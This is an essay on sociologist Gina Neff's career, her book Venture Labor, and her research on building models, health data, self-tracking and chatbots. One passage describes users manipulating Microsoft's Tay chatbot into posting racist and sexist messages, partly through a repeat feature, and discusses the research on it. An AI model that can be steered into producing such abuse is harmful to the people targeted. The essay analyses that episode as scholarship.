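# Gina Neff: from the sociology of tech work to leadership in responsible AI

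## Degrees, posts and honours

Gina Neff is an American sociologist who studies how new technologies affect work and everyday life. She is Professor of Responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London and Deputy CEO of Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a national research programme. She is also executive director of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Her main books are *Venture Labor* (2012), about the people who worked in New York's first internet companies; *Self-Tracking* (2016), written with Dawn Nafus; and the textbook *Human-Centered Data Science* (2022), written with four others.

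The term "sociotechnical" comes up throughout Neff's career. It describes an approach that studies a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it, because its effects depend on all of them. For example, Marion Oswald, a professor at Northumbria University, points out in the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* that police AI tools take in data from one part of the law enforcement system while their outputs can change lives in another. An engineer who checked only the software's accuracy would miss those effects. Neff already held a version of this view as an assistant professor. In Culture Digitally's *Gina Neff*, which dates from that time, she complained of "a hard technological determinism" in business, the belief that technology drives events by itself, and asked scholars not to lose sight of the "mutual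 shaping of technology and society".

"Responsible AI" is a looser term, covering research and practice meant to make AI systems fair, accountable and beneficial to the people they affect. Jeni Tennison, who chairs the panel that advises the UK's Government Digital Service on the subject, uses the phrase alongside "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI" in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026). Sana Khareghani, who chairs RAi UK's work on policy and public engagement, writes in the programme's annual report, RAi UK (2025), that "Responsible AI is not about one thing". The title of Neff's chair at Queen Mary therefore reflects her concerns more than her methods, which come from sociology.

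### From New York to Budapest

Neff took her first degree, in economics and Middle Eastern languages and cultures, at Columbia College in New York in 1993. Before her doctorate she took two MPhils in sociology, one from the Graduate Center of the City University of New York in 2001 and one from Columbia. Magdalene College's *Professor Gina Neff* lists both, though short accounts of her career tend to give only the first. She completed her PhD in sociology at Columbia in 2004 under David Stark, and afterwards stayed on as an outside affiliate of the university's Center on Organizational Innovation.

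She was an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and then in the Department of Communication at the University of Washington. She still held the Washington post when platform.coop's *Gina Neff* listed *Venture Labor* as forthcoming. By then she, John Amman and Tris Carpenter had edited *Surviving the New Economy* (2007), a collection on how workers in technology industries cope with insecure jobs. Washington later promoted her to associate professor. The Center on Organizational Innovation's *Gina Neff* also lists appointments at UCLA and Stanford, without dates.

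Her research at Washington extended beyond internet companies. With Carrie Sturts Dossick she ran the Project on Communication Technology and Organizational Practices, which studied how communication technology changes the design and construction of complex buildings. She also worked on a three-year, Intel-funded study of how social media and consumer health devices affect the organisation of primary care.

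She spent the academic year 2012–13 as a fellow of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and a visiting scholar in media, culture and communication at New York University. She kept her post at the University of Washington during the visit, and *CITP Welcomes This Year's Fellows*, on the Princeton centre's blog Freedom to Tinker, lists that university as her affiliation.

A few years later she was an associate professor at both Washington and the School of Public Policy of Central European University in Budapest. The Budapest post has no firm date, but she held it while *Self-Tracking* was awaiting publication, which puts it in 2015 or early 2016. She also had a fellowship in Budapest at the university's Institute for Advanced Study. Readers of her shorter biographies could easily mistake this for the better-known Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, particularly as she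 was also a fellow at Princeton University.

### Oxford and Cambridge

Neff left Seattle for the University of Oxford, where she joined the Department of Sociology and the Oxford Internet Institute, a department that studies the internet's place in society. The University of Washington records the move but not the year. She was there by 2019, when Oxford gave her a teaching award. She started as Senior Research Fellow and Associate Professor, according to the Women's Forum's *Gina Neff*. She later became Professor of Technology and Society.

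Neff started work at Cambridge in 2021, although 2022 often appears as the year she began. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy announced her appointment on 23 September 2021, in *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre* (2021). Its *Annual report 2021-2022* records that in November 2021 she hosted a panel on online harms and debated the environmental costs of technology in Glasgow during the COP26 climate conference. According to her biography in the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI in the News*, she ran the Cambridge centre while remaining an Oxford professor "until the end of 2022". The two posts therefore overlapped by more than a year, which probably explains the later date.

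The centre is part of CRASSH, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, where Neff also has the title of Director of Research. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy chaired by Andrew Forrest, provides part of its funding. Minderoo made the centre the first member of the Tech Impact Network, a group of university research centres that the foundation supports in several countries. The centre began with four themes: public understanding of digital technology, the future of work, the environmental cost of technology, and trust. It had eight core staff in March 2022.

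Neff leads that team and sets its research agenda, and much of the work involves people outside the centre. In October 2021 the centre ran a two-hour workshop for the parliamentary committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill, with 32 people from Parliament, government, the regulator Ofcom, companies, universities and campaign groups. When she was appointed, Neff spoke of "asserting the primacy of democratic values over corporate interests" and of campaigning for change.

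She also leads Cambridge's Humanitarian Action Programme, according to the Bennett School's *Prof Gina Neff*, and Magdalene College elected her to a Senior Research Fellowship in October 2023.

### Responsible AI UK and Queen Mary

RAi UK started in 2023. The University of Southampton leads it, and its CEO is Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence there. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research, funds RAi UK through its Technology Missions Fund and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council.

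Much of RAi UK's work is giving grants. Three large projects received about £3.5 million each. Oswald's project deals with uncertainty in AI for policing and the courts. Another, led by Maria Liakata at Queen Mary, deals with the limits of large language models in medicine and law. The third, led by the University of Glasgow, is building tools that let people with no background in AI help audit it. The programme also funds training courses and fellowships, and responds to government consultations. Neff co-signed its responses on copyright and on a proposed self-assessment tool for companies that use AI.

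Published figures for the programme's funding differ. Magdalene College puts it at £30 million, the University of Southampton at £31 million and Queen Mary at £33 million. Southampton runs the programme, so its figure is the safest for the original award, and Magdalene's looks like the same sum rounded. Queen Mary's is harder to explain. UKRI added £4 million for the large projects and some smaller ones, which would bring the total to £35 million, so perhaps Queen Mary counted only part of the addition. Southampton describes the programme as lasting four years, but Neff's role on it runs from 2023 to 2028.

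Her title has changed as the programme has grown. She began as head of strategy and a co-investigator, one of the academics responsible for the grant. The University of Cambridge's *Gina Neff* gives her later roles as member of the executive leadership team and chair of the strategy group. In September 2026 RAi UK listed her as Deputy CEO, directly under Ramchurn. A second RAi UK profile, also titled *Professor Gina Neff*, calls her Chair of the Ecosystem Coordination Group. She could hold both titles, because RAi UK divides its work into "pillars", each with its own chair, and one pillar coordinates Britain's scattered responsible AI projects. Jack Stilgoe of University College London is that pillar's deputy chair. Neff is most likely Deputy CEO of the whole programme and also runs this pillar.

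Queen Mary University of London appointed Neff Professor of Responsible AI at the Digital Environment Research Institute (DERI), its institute for AI and data science. The university's undated announcement, *Digital Environment Research Institute welcomes two new professors*, was online by late September 2024. DERI's director, Greg Slabaugh, named responsible and trustworthy AI as one of the institute's areas of growth, along with AI for biomedicine and healthcare, and the university hired Venet Osmani as a professor of clinical AI at the same time. Neff described Queen Mary as a place to "anchor research on the impact of AI on people's lives". She holds the chair alongside her Cambridge post.

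Neff also has roles in two smaller projects. She is associate director of the Digital Good Network, which connects British researchers who ask what good digital technology would look like. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) has given the network £4 million for 2022 to 2027. She also led a £425,000 share of AI4TRUST, a €6.4 million European Union project to build a dashboard that would help journalists and policymakers spot false information early. Magdalene College lists her time as 0.4 of a full-time post for RAi UK, 0.15 for the network and 0.1 for AI4TRUST.

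### Honours

Neff won her main academic prize for *Venture Labor*, which shared the 2013 book award from the American Sociological Association's section on communication and information technologies. Some accounts of her career wrongly credit the award to *Self-Tracking*, which did not come out until 2016.

In 2019, the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, awarded Neff a Mid-Career Fellowship, and Oxford's Social Sciences Division gave her a Teaching Excellence Award. Magdalene College describes the teaching award as recognition for doctoral supervision, while the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Professor Gina Neff* describes it as an award for leading the Oxford Internet Institute's doctoral programmes.

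In 2021 she led the team behind the *A to Z of AI*, an online guide for the general public that was part of Google's AI skills training. The guide reached more than a million people in 17 languages. It won the Webby for best educational website, a prize for internet work from the International Academy of Digital Arts and Sciences.

Her biographies at Oxford and Cambridge mention prizes in engineering as well as in the social sciences, but none of them names an engineering prize or the body that awarded it. Her research with Dossick on the construction industry seems the most likely basis for such a prize, though this is a guess.

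She has also appeared on lists, which carry less weight than a juried prize. The Women's Forum mentions that she is on the "100+ Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" list. In 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included her in a round-up of women in science and engineering for the International Day of Women and Girls in Science.

### Boards, advisory work and funders

Neff joined the board of the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit that supports research, in 2022. She also sits on the boards of the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, and Reset.tech, which works on digital threats to democracy. She has served on the ESRC's Strategic Advisory Network since 2021, and in 2023 she was on a joint steering committee of the Royal Society and the US National Academies on researchers' access to data. Before RAi UK existed, she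 chaired the scientific committee of UKRI's programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, whose research hub Ramchurn directed.

Neff has advised UNESCO, the OECD, the Women's Forum for the Economy and Society, and Data & Society, a research institute in New York. She has also advised the investment firm GMG Ventures on responsible technology and chaired the board of Bright, a social media start-up.

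Neff has disclosed that companies funded some of her research. In the American part of her career, her funders were the National Science Foundation, Intel and Microsoft Research. While at Oxford, she published a statement of interests through the Oxford Internet Institute, covering the previous five years. In it she named Google, Microsoft, the British Academy, the Leverhulme Trust and two of the UK's public research councils as supporters of her work and her students' work. She also listed more than twenty organisations for which she had given paid talks or training or had served as an unpaid adviser, including the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the Royal Society, the bank ING and the Minderoo Foundation, but she did not mark which of them had paid her. She listed her consultancy clients separately, including the ESRC, UNESCO and the OECD.

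## Venture Labor and who bears the risk of a start-up

*Venture Labor* (MIT Press, 2012), the book that won Neff the 2013 award, is about the people who worked in Silicon Alley, the cluster of internet and new-media companies in New York during the first dot-com boom of the 1990s. They were employees who earned wages and whose bosses could dismiss them at short notice, but many acted as if they were the company's backers. They worked extra hours, trained themselves, spent evenings making contacts and sometimes invested their own money. Neff called this "venture labor", a play on venture capital, the money that specialist investors put into young companies in exchange for part ownership. Robinson (2017), in *Entrepreneuring the Good Life?*, quotes her shortest definition, the "explicit expression of entrepreneurial values by non-entrepreneurs".

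### How the risk moved to employees

Neff's argument starts with changes that began before the internet companies existed. American employers cut permanent jobs and used more flexible labour, while government reduced its support for workers. Hirsch (2017), in *Venture Labor and Media Work*, gives the example of companies replacing pensions with 401(k) accounts, retirement savings that employees set up and carry from job to job. Politicians encouraged the change. For example, Neff described in The American Prospect, as a doctoral student soon after the dot-com crash, how Bill Clinton's Democratic Party platform in the early 1990s offered workers a "greater stake in the success of their enterprises" if they would accept more responsibility and flexibility.

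Those changes explain why jobs became less secure. To explain why anyone would find insecurity attractive, Neff draws on the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. She noticed that taking a risk also sounds like a decision, while uncertainty sounds like something that happens to a person. Someone who could not count on a secure job anyway could therefore describe an insecure one as a risk worth taking, and feel more in control. Sherman (2014) writes in *Gina Neff, Venture Labor* that Silicon Alley's employees welcomed risk in return for autonomy at work.

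Start-up workers invested time, skills, contacts and forgone pay in companies they did not control. When the stock market crashed in 2000, they lost much of that investment. In Neff's last round of interviews, after the crash, people who had lost their jobs tended to blame their own choices rather than the market or the industry. Neff thought this had political consequences, because people who see a lay-off as a bad personal bet have little reason to act together. In her account, venture labor was a response to economic change, and the boom made it look glamorous. She did not think that workers' attitudes had caused their insecurity.

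### The evidence from Silicon Alley

Neff studied Silicon Alley from 1996 to 2002, through both the boom and the crash. She interviewed 54 people, including some company owners, took part in the industry's social life, and read its trade press and the news coverage of it. She also mapped who went to about 900 industry social events, which together had more than 8,000 participants. She called this combination of methods "network ethnography".

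She sorted her interviewees by how they justified their jobs, and found three strategies for handling risk:

- **Creative (40 percent).** These people judged a job by its projects. Good work would go into a portfolio and help them find the next job if the company failed, so the danger was spending months on something dull. Many had studied the arts and had arrived before the boom.
- **Actuarial (35 percent).** An actuary calculates risks for an insurer. People in this group estimated how risky each company was and looked for a safe one. One of them dismissed stock options, the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, as "Vegas roulette".
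- **Financial (25 percent).** These people treated a job as an investment, studied the company's business model and wanted options. Most had arrived after the stock market heated up.

With 54 interviewees, the groups come to about 22, 19 and 13 people, so the percentages are a poor guide to the industry. Still, the popular image of the dot-com worker, someone gambling on getting rich, fits only the smallest group. Schulz (2017), in *Labor on the Cutting Edge*, describes the actuarial group differently, as "employment entrepreneurs" who build up their skills so that they can always move on. That attitude is bolder than looking for a safe haven, which suggests that the boundaries between the groups depend partly on who draws them.

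In the book, Neff describes workers as actively embracing risk, but in the earlier American Prospect article she wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of her interviewees were unenthusiastic about the entrepreneurial behaviour their jobs forced on them. The two accounts are consistent if "embracing" risk means accepting it for the sake of something else, which is how Sherman reads the book.

Contacts were these workers' main protection, and Neff examines them in the chapter "Why Networks Failed". She draws on sociologist Mark Granovetter's well-known idea that acquaintances are often more useful than close friends for finding work because they hear about different jobs. Early Silicon Alley parties brought together people from many occupations, but later ones split into a crowd of artists and a crowd of business and finance people, with few people linking the two. When the market fell, workers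 had fewer people outside their own circle to turn to. Dependence on networking also tended to exclude people by gender, age and race. This part of the book has the most data behind it, although party attendance is only indirect evidence of who helped whom to get a job.

### Why take the job?

In an invented example, an employee gives up $20,000 a year for three years to work at a start-up, in return for options with a 10 percent chance of being worth $300,000. The expected gain is $30,000, half of the $60,000 given up. To break even on average, the employee would need a 20 percent chance of success, and even then the options would be worthless four times out of five. Unlike the employee, who has only one job, an investor could hold stakes in fifty such companies and, at those odds, expect about ten to pay off.

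On these figures, nobody should take the job for the money. The book explains why people took such jobs anyway. One reason is that many had no $60,000 to give up. Creative workers often found internet companies paid better and were more secure than their alternatives. Some of the people Neff quotes in The American Prospect had been waitressing or temping, and she writes that they had "little or nothing to lose". Others wanted interesting work or a way out of a slow career. A 28-year-old junior producer left book publishing for a company he chose because it at least had revenues. He started the month the technology crash began and lost his job eight months later.

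The example also assumes that the employee knows the odds, but nobody in 1998 could have said whether the chance was 10 percent or 1 percent. In Knight's terms, the choice involved uncertainty rather than risk. The example further assumes that the employee receives options, though Neff reports that very few companies offered them to staff broadly. Over two years, dot-com companies across the United States cut more than 150,000 jobs, about as many as New York's entire internet industry had at its peak. "You're all family until you're not," one former employee told Neff.

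### The companion works

Neff worked out parts of this argument in earlier papers. The most optimistic is *Permanently beta* (2004), a book chapter she wrote with David Stark, her doctoral supervisor. Software companies call a test version a "beta", and Neff and Stark pointed out that the internet allows a product to stay in testing indefinitely, because its makers can keep updating it. They saw room for users to take part in that process. Students discussing the chapter in the comments on *Guest Speaker* (2007), a class blog post, had doubts. One used the Firefox browser without ever trying to improve it, and another thought the average user just sees the "most current version".

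Neff, Elizabeth Wissinger and Sharon Zukin took a darker view of flexible work in *Entrepreneurial labor among cultural producers* (2005), an article on "cool" jobs in "hot" industries. They used interviews and observation to compare New York's internet workers with its fashion models. Both groups wanted autonomy, creativity and excitement, and both had come to see high risks as normal, encouraged by the "promise of one Big Job being right around the corner". The comparison makes it harder to blame the internet for this behaviour, since models behaved the same way without it. The researchers also claimed that media images of these glamorous jobs taught workers in other industries how to behave when their own jobs became insecure. That is plausible, but interviews with models and internet workers cannot establish what people in other industries learned.

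Most people in *Venture Labor* face their problems alone, whereas *Surviving the New Economy*, the 2007 collection that Neff co-edited, is about collective responses. Its case studies, from the United States and abroad, cover traditional union bargaining and newer ways for technology workers to organise. Neff had been following such efforts for some time, and in The American Prospect she cited a study in which the Washington Alliance of Technology Workers, a Seattle union, found that more than a third of the area's high-tech workers were unemployed.

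### Can one boom in one city support the claim?

Reviewers mostly liked *Venture Labor*. Sherman praised the network analysis and noted that few books on the decline of industrial society had looked closely at people's attitudes and experiences. She thought the concept of venture labor would apply to other occupations and be useful to policymakers.

Another reviewer admired the detail but had two objections. Neff had written that individual justifications together "functioned as an emergent social structure", and the reviewer thought this came close to methodological individualism, the view that society is no more than the sum of individual choices. The reviewer also argued that Neff did not foresee some developments after 2002. Many Silicon Alley veterans, especially those with technical skills, found a place in the next wave of internet companies, and New York's freelancers gained their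 own union. If so, the crash harmed some of them less in the long run than it seemed to at the time.

Robinson thinks the book describes more than New York in the 1990s, and calls its subjects "canaries in a coal mine" for everyone else's working life. Her essay opens a 2017 forum on the book in the *International Journal of Communication*, which grew out of two conference panels in 2014. Neff edited the forum with Robinson and Schulz, so its contributors were sympathetic.

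The closest thing to a second case is Marwick's (2017) *Entrepreneurial Subjects*. She did similar fieldwork in San Francisco's technology industry between about 2005 and 2009, and found that the same habits had grown stronger. Workers had to present an employable version of themselves on social media at all hours, whereas Neff's interviewees had mostly done so at work and at parties. This is good evidence that venture labor survived into a second boom, but weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, because San Francisco was another centre of venture-funded technology.

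Sharone (2017), in *Discourses of Control and Free Agency*, studied a broader group of white-collar workers who had been out of work for at least three months. They blamed themselves much as Neff's interviewees had, with remarks like "I feel like a loser". Sharone traces this partly to the advice in self-help books that success depends on job seekers' own passion and attitude. The best known of these books, *What Color Is Your Parachute?*, first came out in the early 1970s. This early date supports Neff's view that a long shift towards individual responsibility was under way, but it fits poorly with the image of the canary, because other professionals were getting the same message decades before Silicon Alley.

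The claim looks weakest for people with less skill or status. In *How Venture Labor Sheds Light on the Digital Platform Economy*, Casilli (2017) notes that Neff studied skilled workers, while online platforms pay crowds of people pennies for small tasks. He sees the same mixture of apparent freedom and real dependence on the platforms, but also growing conflict over who gets the profits. Banet-Weiser (2017), in *The Culture of Continuous Labor*, asks who has the privilege of building a personal brand. Hirsch, struck by how little backlash venture labor had caused, mentions successful lawsuits against firms such as FedEx over whether drivers are employees or self-employed. Those drivers had insecure work without the enthusiasm, which suggests that insecurity spreads more easily than enthusiasm for it.

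Neff wrote the forum's closing essay, but she did not directly answer the objection about one city and one boom. In Neff (2017), *Conclusion*, she called Silicon Alley a "historical moment" and welcomed attempts to extend her theory to wider economic changes. She also acknowledged that the political lesson depends on the observer, who may see entrepreneurial behaviour as individuals gaining power or as companies squeezing value out of informal work. Her own sympathies are fairly clear, since the essay discusses how scholars might help combat exploitation.

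### Later evidence

*Invisible Labor* (2025) applies the idea of venture labor to open-source software, which volunteers often write without pay. The paper links venture labor to "hope labor", a term Kuehn and Corrigan introduced in 2013 for unpaid online work done in the hope of a job later. Open-source websites publicly record each person's contributions, so the work can serve as a portfolio, much as projects did for Neff's creative group. Benjamin Shestakofsky, who wrote a book about life inside a single start-up, puts more weight on the investors. In UC Press' *Q&A with Benjamin Shestakofsky, author of Behind the Startup*, he argues that venture capitalists set the agenda for new technology, most recently for generative AI.

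The largest body of evidence on who bears the risk comes from economics. *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* (Bai, 2025) studies what happens to people who join start-ups when investors' money is plentiful. Bai matched 39,000 American start-ups with the online career histories of more than 700,000 college-educated workers from 2003 to 2018. Funding might rise because a local industry is doing well, so Bai predicted each market's funding from what its usual investors were doing elsewhere in the country.

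When venture funding in a local industry doubled, employment at its start-ups rose by 39 percent, but departures rose by 44 percent. New recruits were 3.5 percentage points more likely to leave within two years. They were also less likely to be working at any company that had ever had venture backing two years after joining, so they were not just moving to other start-ups. Start-ups that got their first funding when venture money was plentiful failed more often, which is probably why the jobs ended sooner.

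The damage was greatest for scientists, engineers and other technical staff. A doubling of funding at the time they joined set their careers back by about nine months of seniority over five years, while people in business and management roles suffered much less. Bai attributes the difference to technical skills being more closely tied to a particular technology and losing value when it fails. The reviewer of *Venture Labor* saw nearly the opposite among Silicon Alley's veterans, though in a different period, with technical people recovering best.

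Bai's results, which cover many cities and industries, support Neff's central point that employees carry much of the risk of a start-up. Career histories cannot show why people joined or whom they blamed afterwards, so the cultural half of Neff's argument still rests mainly on interviews. Bai also compared start-up workers in hot markets with those in cooler ones, which leaves open whether start-up workers would have done better in ordinary jobs. Work by Hombert and Matray (2023), which Bai cites, gives a more direct clue for Neff's own period. It found that skilled workers who joined the information and communications technology sector during the late-1990s boom had lower earnings in the long term.

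## Research on data and chatbots in everyday use

*Venture Labor* is about people who were building new technology. In most of her later research, Neff studied builders, doctors, patients, chatbot users and others who had to fit someone else's technology into jobs and lives that already had their own rules. She and her collaborators mainly observed and interviewed these people and read what they wrote online. The researchers wanted to know what people did with a technology after it arrived, which often differed from what its makers had promised.

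### Shared models on the building site

Building information modelling (BIM) lets people design a building in three-dimensional software before construction starts. Each specialist draws one system, such as the pipes or the wiring, and the software combines the drawings and shows conflicts, such as a duct running through a beam. BIM's promoters expected that sharing a model would lead architects, engineers and builders to work together more closely.

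Neff examined that expectation with Carrie Sturts Dossick, a specialist in construction management. *Organizational Divisions in BIM-Enabled Commercial Construction* (Dossick and Neff, 2010) followed two projects in one city, an office building and a 300-unit residential tower. Researchers attended the weekly meetings where subcontractors' designers went through the combined model, for 12 months on the office building and seven on the tower. They also interviewed 65 architects, engineers and builders from across the United States who worked on neither project.

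The designers who met each week cooperated, phoning one another between meetings and changing their drawings to make room for other systems. But they had trouble with the architects and engineers who weren't at the meetings and whose decisions they depended on. At the office building, they waited months for drawings of the structural steel, although an error of a few inches in a beam's position could ruin months of work. The contractor's coordinator heard that the drawings were unfinished, while finished steel was already arriving on site. The drawings that eventually came were flat PDFs, six months old and stamped "not for construction purposes".

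Dossick and Neff explain the division by three conflicting obligations. A plumbing designer has to get the plumbing right, help finish the building and earn money for an employer. The project team breaks up when the building is done, but the employer remains. The software connected the drawings but did not change the contracts, budgets or legal risks. One engineer was happy to answer questions but had no budget left for the job. Other engineers said their firms avoided sharing three-dimensional models because of legal liability. The electrical subcontractor replaced its designer on the office project with someone who had little experience, which slowed everybody down.

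Many of the designers blamed the coordinator, whom one called "a little bit green". Dossick and Neff thought he was being blamed for the project's poor organisation. A formal question to an engineer had to go through the contractor and the architect, and the answer had to come back the same way. They thought the industry was relying on strong individual leaders to make up for such poor organisation.

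A companion paper, *A Case Study of the Failure of Digital Communication to Cross Knowledge Boundaries* (Neff, Fiore-Silfvast and Dossick, 2010), traced part of the problem to the software. It added a third project, a laboratory whose design meetings used paper plans. An architect can leave a paper sketch vague while ideas are still forming, but a digital model requires definite choices. One architect described clients who saw a model and thought they were getting green walls and wooden doors, which the designers had put in only because the model had to show something. The precision also helped at times. Builders said disputes over whose pipe was in the way became less hostile once everyone could see the clash.

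The comparison between paper and software is imperfect because the laboratory was at a much earlier stage of design, when vagueness is more useful. A more general objection, which applies to much of Neff's research, is that small qualitative studies can show how something happens but not how often. Both projects that used BIM had the same general contractor, and the people on them thought both were badly led. The outside interviews suggest that the problem was not confined to one city, but the researchers found interviewees through other interviewees' recommendations, so they could not estimate what share of building projects had it.

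### What a patient and a doctor want from the same data

Neff next studied health data with Brittany Fiore-Gartland, who had worked on the construction research under the name Fiore-Silfvast. For *Communication, Mediation, and the Expectations of Data* (Fiore-Gartland and Neff, 2015), they interviewed 43 clinicians, technology designers and users. They also spent two years attending health technology events and meetings of Quantified Self, a movement of people who collect data about themselves, and five days observing a rural project that monitored chronically ill patients at home.

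Blood pressure is one example of the disagreement they found. One doctor said that two standard readings in a clinic can identify a patient at high risk of heart disease, which has a known treatment. If a patient brought in 1,000 readings from home and some were high, the doctor said, "I don't know what the risk of that is". But the person at home may want those extra readings. One self-tracker measured his blood pressure when he woke up and after every cappuccino for ten days, and found that it reached an unhealthy level after three cups. He wanted to learn something about himself, whereas the doctor wanted a number that would help to choose a treatment. Doctors also worry about liability if they receive an alarming reading and do nothing. One physician would accept step counts from patients but considered blood pressure readings risky for that reason.

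Fiore-Gartland and Neff call such differing expectations "data valences". The doctor's expectation is "actionability" and the self-tracker's is "discovery". They describe four others:

- "Self-evidence" is the belief that data need no interpretation.
- "Transparency" is the expectation that people should be able to see and share data.
- "Truthiness" is the feeling that numbers are truer than a person's own account.
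- "Connection" is the use of data as a reason to talk. In the rural project, a patient phoned her case manager to ask why the monitoring device had changed its questions. The answers mattered less to the case manager than the chance to find out how she was.

The idea works best when everyone accepts that the numbers are accurate, and less well in the case of a woman who believed that metals had made her ill. An alternative practitioner's tests found high levels of metals, and she hoped the results would persuade her doctor, but he told her "this is not real data". She did want something from the data that he didn't, which was proof that she was ill. But he also doubted the test, perhaps rightly, and better communication would not settle whether it was accurate.

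The paper cites a 2013 survey by the consultancy Accenture as a rough indication of how common such conflicts are. In the survey, 82 percent of American doctors wanted patients to help update their medical records, but only 31 percent thought patients should have full access to them.

### Who learns from self-tracking

Neff and Dawn Nafus, an anthropologist at Intel, focus on the patient's side of this disagreement in *Self-Tracking* (2016). They argue that people can learn a lot from records of their sleep, food or symptoms if they are free to ask their own questions. They also treat tracking as a social activity in which people compare notes and learn from one another. At Quantified Self meetings, for example, speakers explain what they did, how they did it and what they learned.

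Control over the data affects who can learn from it. The company behind a device usually decides what it measures, how the app presents the results and who else receives them. Someone who suspects that poor sleep brings on migraines may need to export the sleep data from the app and compare it with a diary. If the app does not allow this, the user has only the company's charts, while the company can study all its customers' records together. American health data rules add to this imbalance because they cover a clinic's records but often not a fitness tracker's.

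Better access to their own data would help some people more than others, because analysing it takes time and skill. Some would also rather not analyse it. A self-tracker with a chronic illness told Fiore-Gartland and Neff, "I just want to live; I don't always want to know." In 2023, Neff published a paper with J. L. Freeman on self-tracking by adolescents.

### Advice for data scientists and the public

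*Human-Centered Data Science* (2022), a textbook Neff wrote with Cecilia Aragon, Shion Guha, Marina Kogan and Michael Muller, is for people who build data systems. Its main point is that data scientists make choices at every stage of a project, and that these choices affect the result even when they look purely technical. The book tells practitioners to make those choices openly, question them and learn about the social setting the data came from.

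If a hospital wanted to predict which patients would miss appointments, data scientists following this advice would first ask what the prediction was for, because reminding patients to come is very different from giving away their slots. When collecting the data, they would ask reception staff how the records were made, and might learn that some patients had "missed" appointments because their letters went to old addresses. During cleaning, they would record what they deleted, since incomplete records may belong mostly to people who move often. They would check whether the finished model made more mistakes about some groups than others. When presenting the results, they would explain the uncertainty to the staff who had to act on them.

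All this takes time, and the construction research suggests why good advice might not be enough. Data scientists also have employers, whose budgets and deadlines can outweigh what is best for the project.

At Oxford, Neff led research in several countries on how different industries were adopting AI. One study, Data Work, looked at how new kinds of data change the way people cooperate and make sense of information in their jobs. Another, AI & Data Diversity, aimed to improve public understanding of the everyday decisions behind AI systems. The *A to Z of AI*, the Webby-winning guide her team made with Google, has a similar aim and introduces the subject in short alphabetical entries.

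### From Tay to Replika

Neff's research on chatbots, with the communication scholar Peter Nagy, grew out of an argument about the word "affordance". The psychologist James Gibson used it for the actions that an environment makes possible, such as sheltering in a cave. Technology researchers later used it mostly for a product's features. In 2015 Nagy and Neff proposed "imagined affordances", which include users' beliefs about what a technology can do, even mistaken ones, as well as its material properties and its designers' intentions. For example, some Facebook users did not know that an algorithm chose which posts they saw, and blamed themselves for missing their friends' news.

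The design researcher Don Norman had already distinguished what users think they can do from what they can do. Nagy and Neff's version of affordance makes this distinction harder to keep, because it counts a mistaken belief as part of the affordance. Their version makes more sense for software that changes in response to its users, since their beliefs can affect what the software does.

Tay was an early example of such software. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016, gave it the personality of a young American woman and designed it to learn from its conversations. Some users set out to make it post racist and sexist messages, partly by using a feature that made it repeat what they typed. Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours, brought it back a week later and quickly withdrew it again. The company blamed a coordinated attack, while critics blamed Microsoft for releasing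 an easily abused bot on a site known for harassment.

Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, from the two weeks after its release. They read the tweets for recurring themes, compared their interpretations, and found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim corrupted by human nastiness and held people responsible. Others saw it as a threat, mentioned films such as *The Terminator*, and held the technology responsible.

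Neff and Nagy thought both explanations were incomplete. They argued that the users and the bot had produced the behaviour jointly, which they called "symbiotic agency". Users supplied the offensive material, and Microsoft's software turned it into public posts under Tay's name. Users then shared screenshots that showed others what to try. The word "symbiotic" slightly overstates the case, because Tay depended on its users much more than the reverse.

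The tweets are weak evidence for joint agency. They show whom people blamed rather than what caused Tay's behaviour, and the paper does not report how many fell under each theme. The comparison with XiaoIce is stronger evidence. XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot in China, used related technology and had 20 million registered users without a similar disaster, which suggests that the code alone did not determine the outcome. But the two bots also differed in language, training and platform, and much of the information about XiaoIce's success came from Microsoft.

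Joint agency also leaves open who should answer for the damage. In *Tay is you*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) argue that a bot cannot bear direct responsibility, because responsibility requires agency and rationality. This is compatible with the account of Neff and Nagy, who did not think Tay had the full agency of a person. A bot can therefore contribute to harm for which people remain responsible.

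In *Conjuring algorithms*, Nagy and Neff (2024) examined the technology industry's publicity as one source of people's beliefs about technology, which may affect how they use it. They used three principles of stage magic to analyze how OpenAI discussed ChatGPT, and argued that technology leaders present algorithms as magical. This kind of analysis can show what impression a company's language gives, but not how many people believed it.

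Neff and Nagy's latest chatbot paper, *The quasi-domestication of social chatbots* (2025), is about Replika, an app that gives millions of people an AI friend or romantic partner. In February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, Replika removed erotic roleplay. According to *Me and My Bot* (2026), users flooded the discussion site Reddit with posts about grief and betrayal, and moderators posted suicide prevention resources. Neff and Nagy studied posts from a Reddit community about Replika to see how people coped with this and other changes that year.

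They used domestication theory, which describes how people "tame" a new technology by working it into their routines until it becomes ordinary. A television stays tame once a household is used to it, but the company that owns Replika can change a companion's behaviour overnight. *The quasi-domestication of social chatbots* calls Replika "quasi-domesticated" because its users have to keep finding new ways to fit it into their lives.

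Replika changes the picture that Neff and Nagy drew from Tay. Twitter users changed Tay's behaviour in a few hours, and Microsoft had to react. Replika's users had to react to changes the company made to a bot that some of them had spent months or years getting attached to. Users and software may still produce a conversation together, but the company can change the software whenever it likes. The 2016 paper gave this control less attention, perhaps because Tay was not online long enough for many people to get attached to it.

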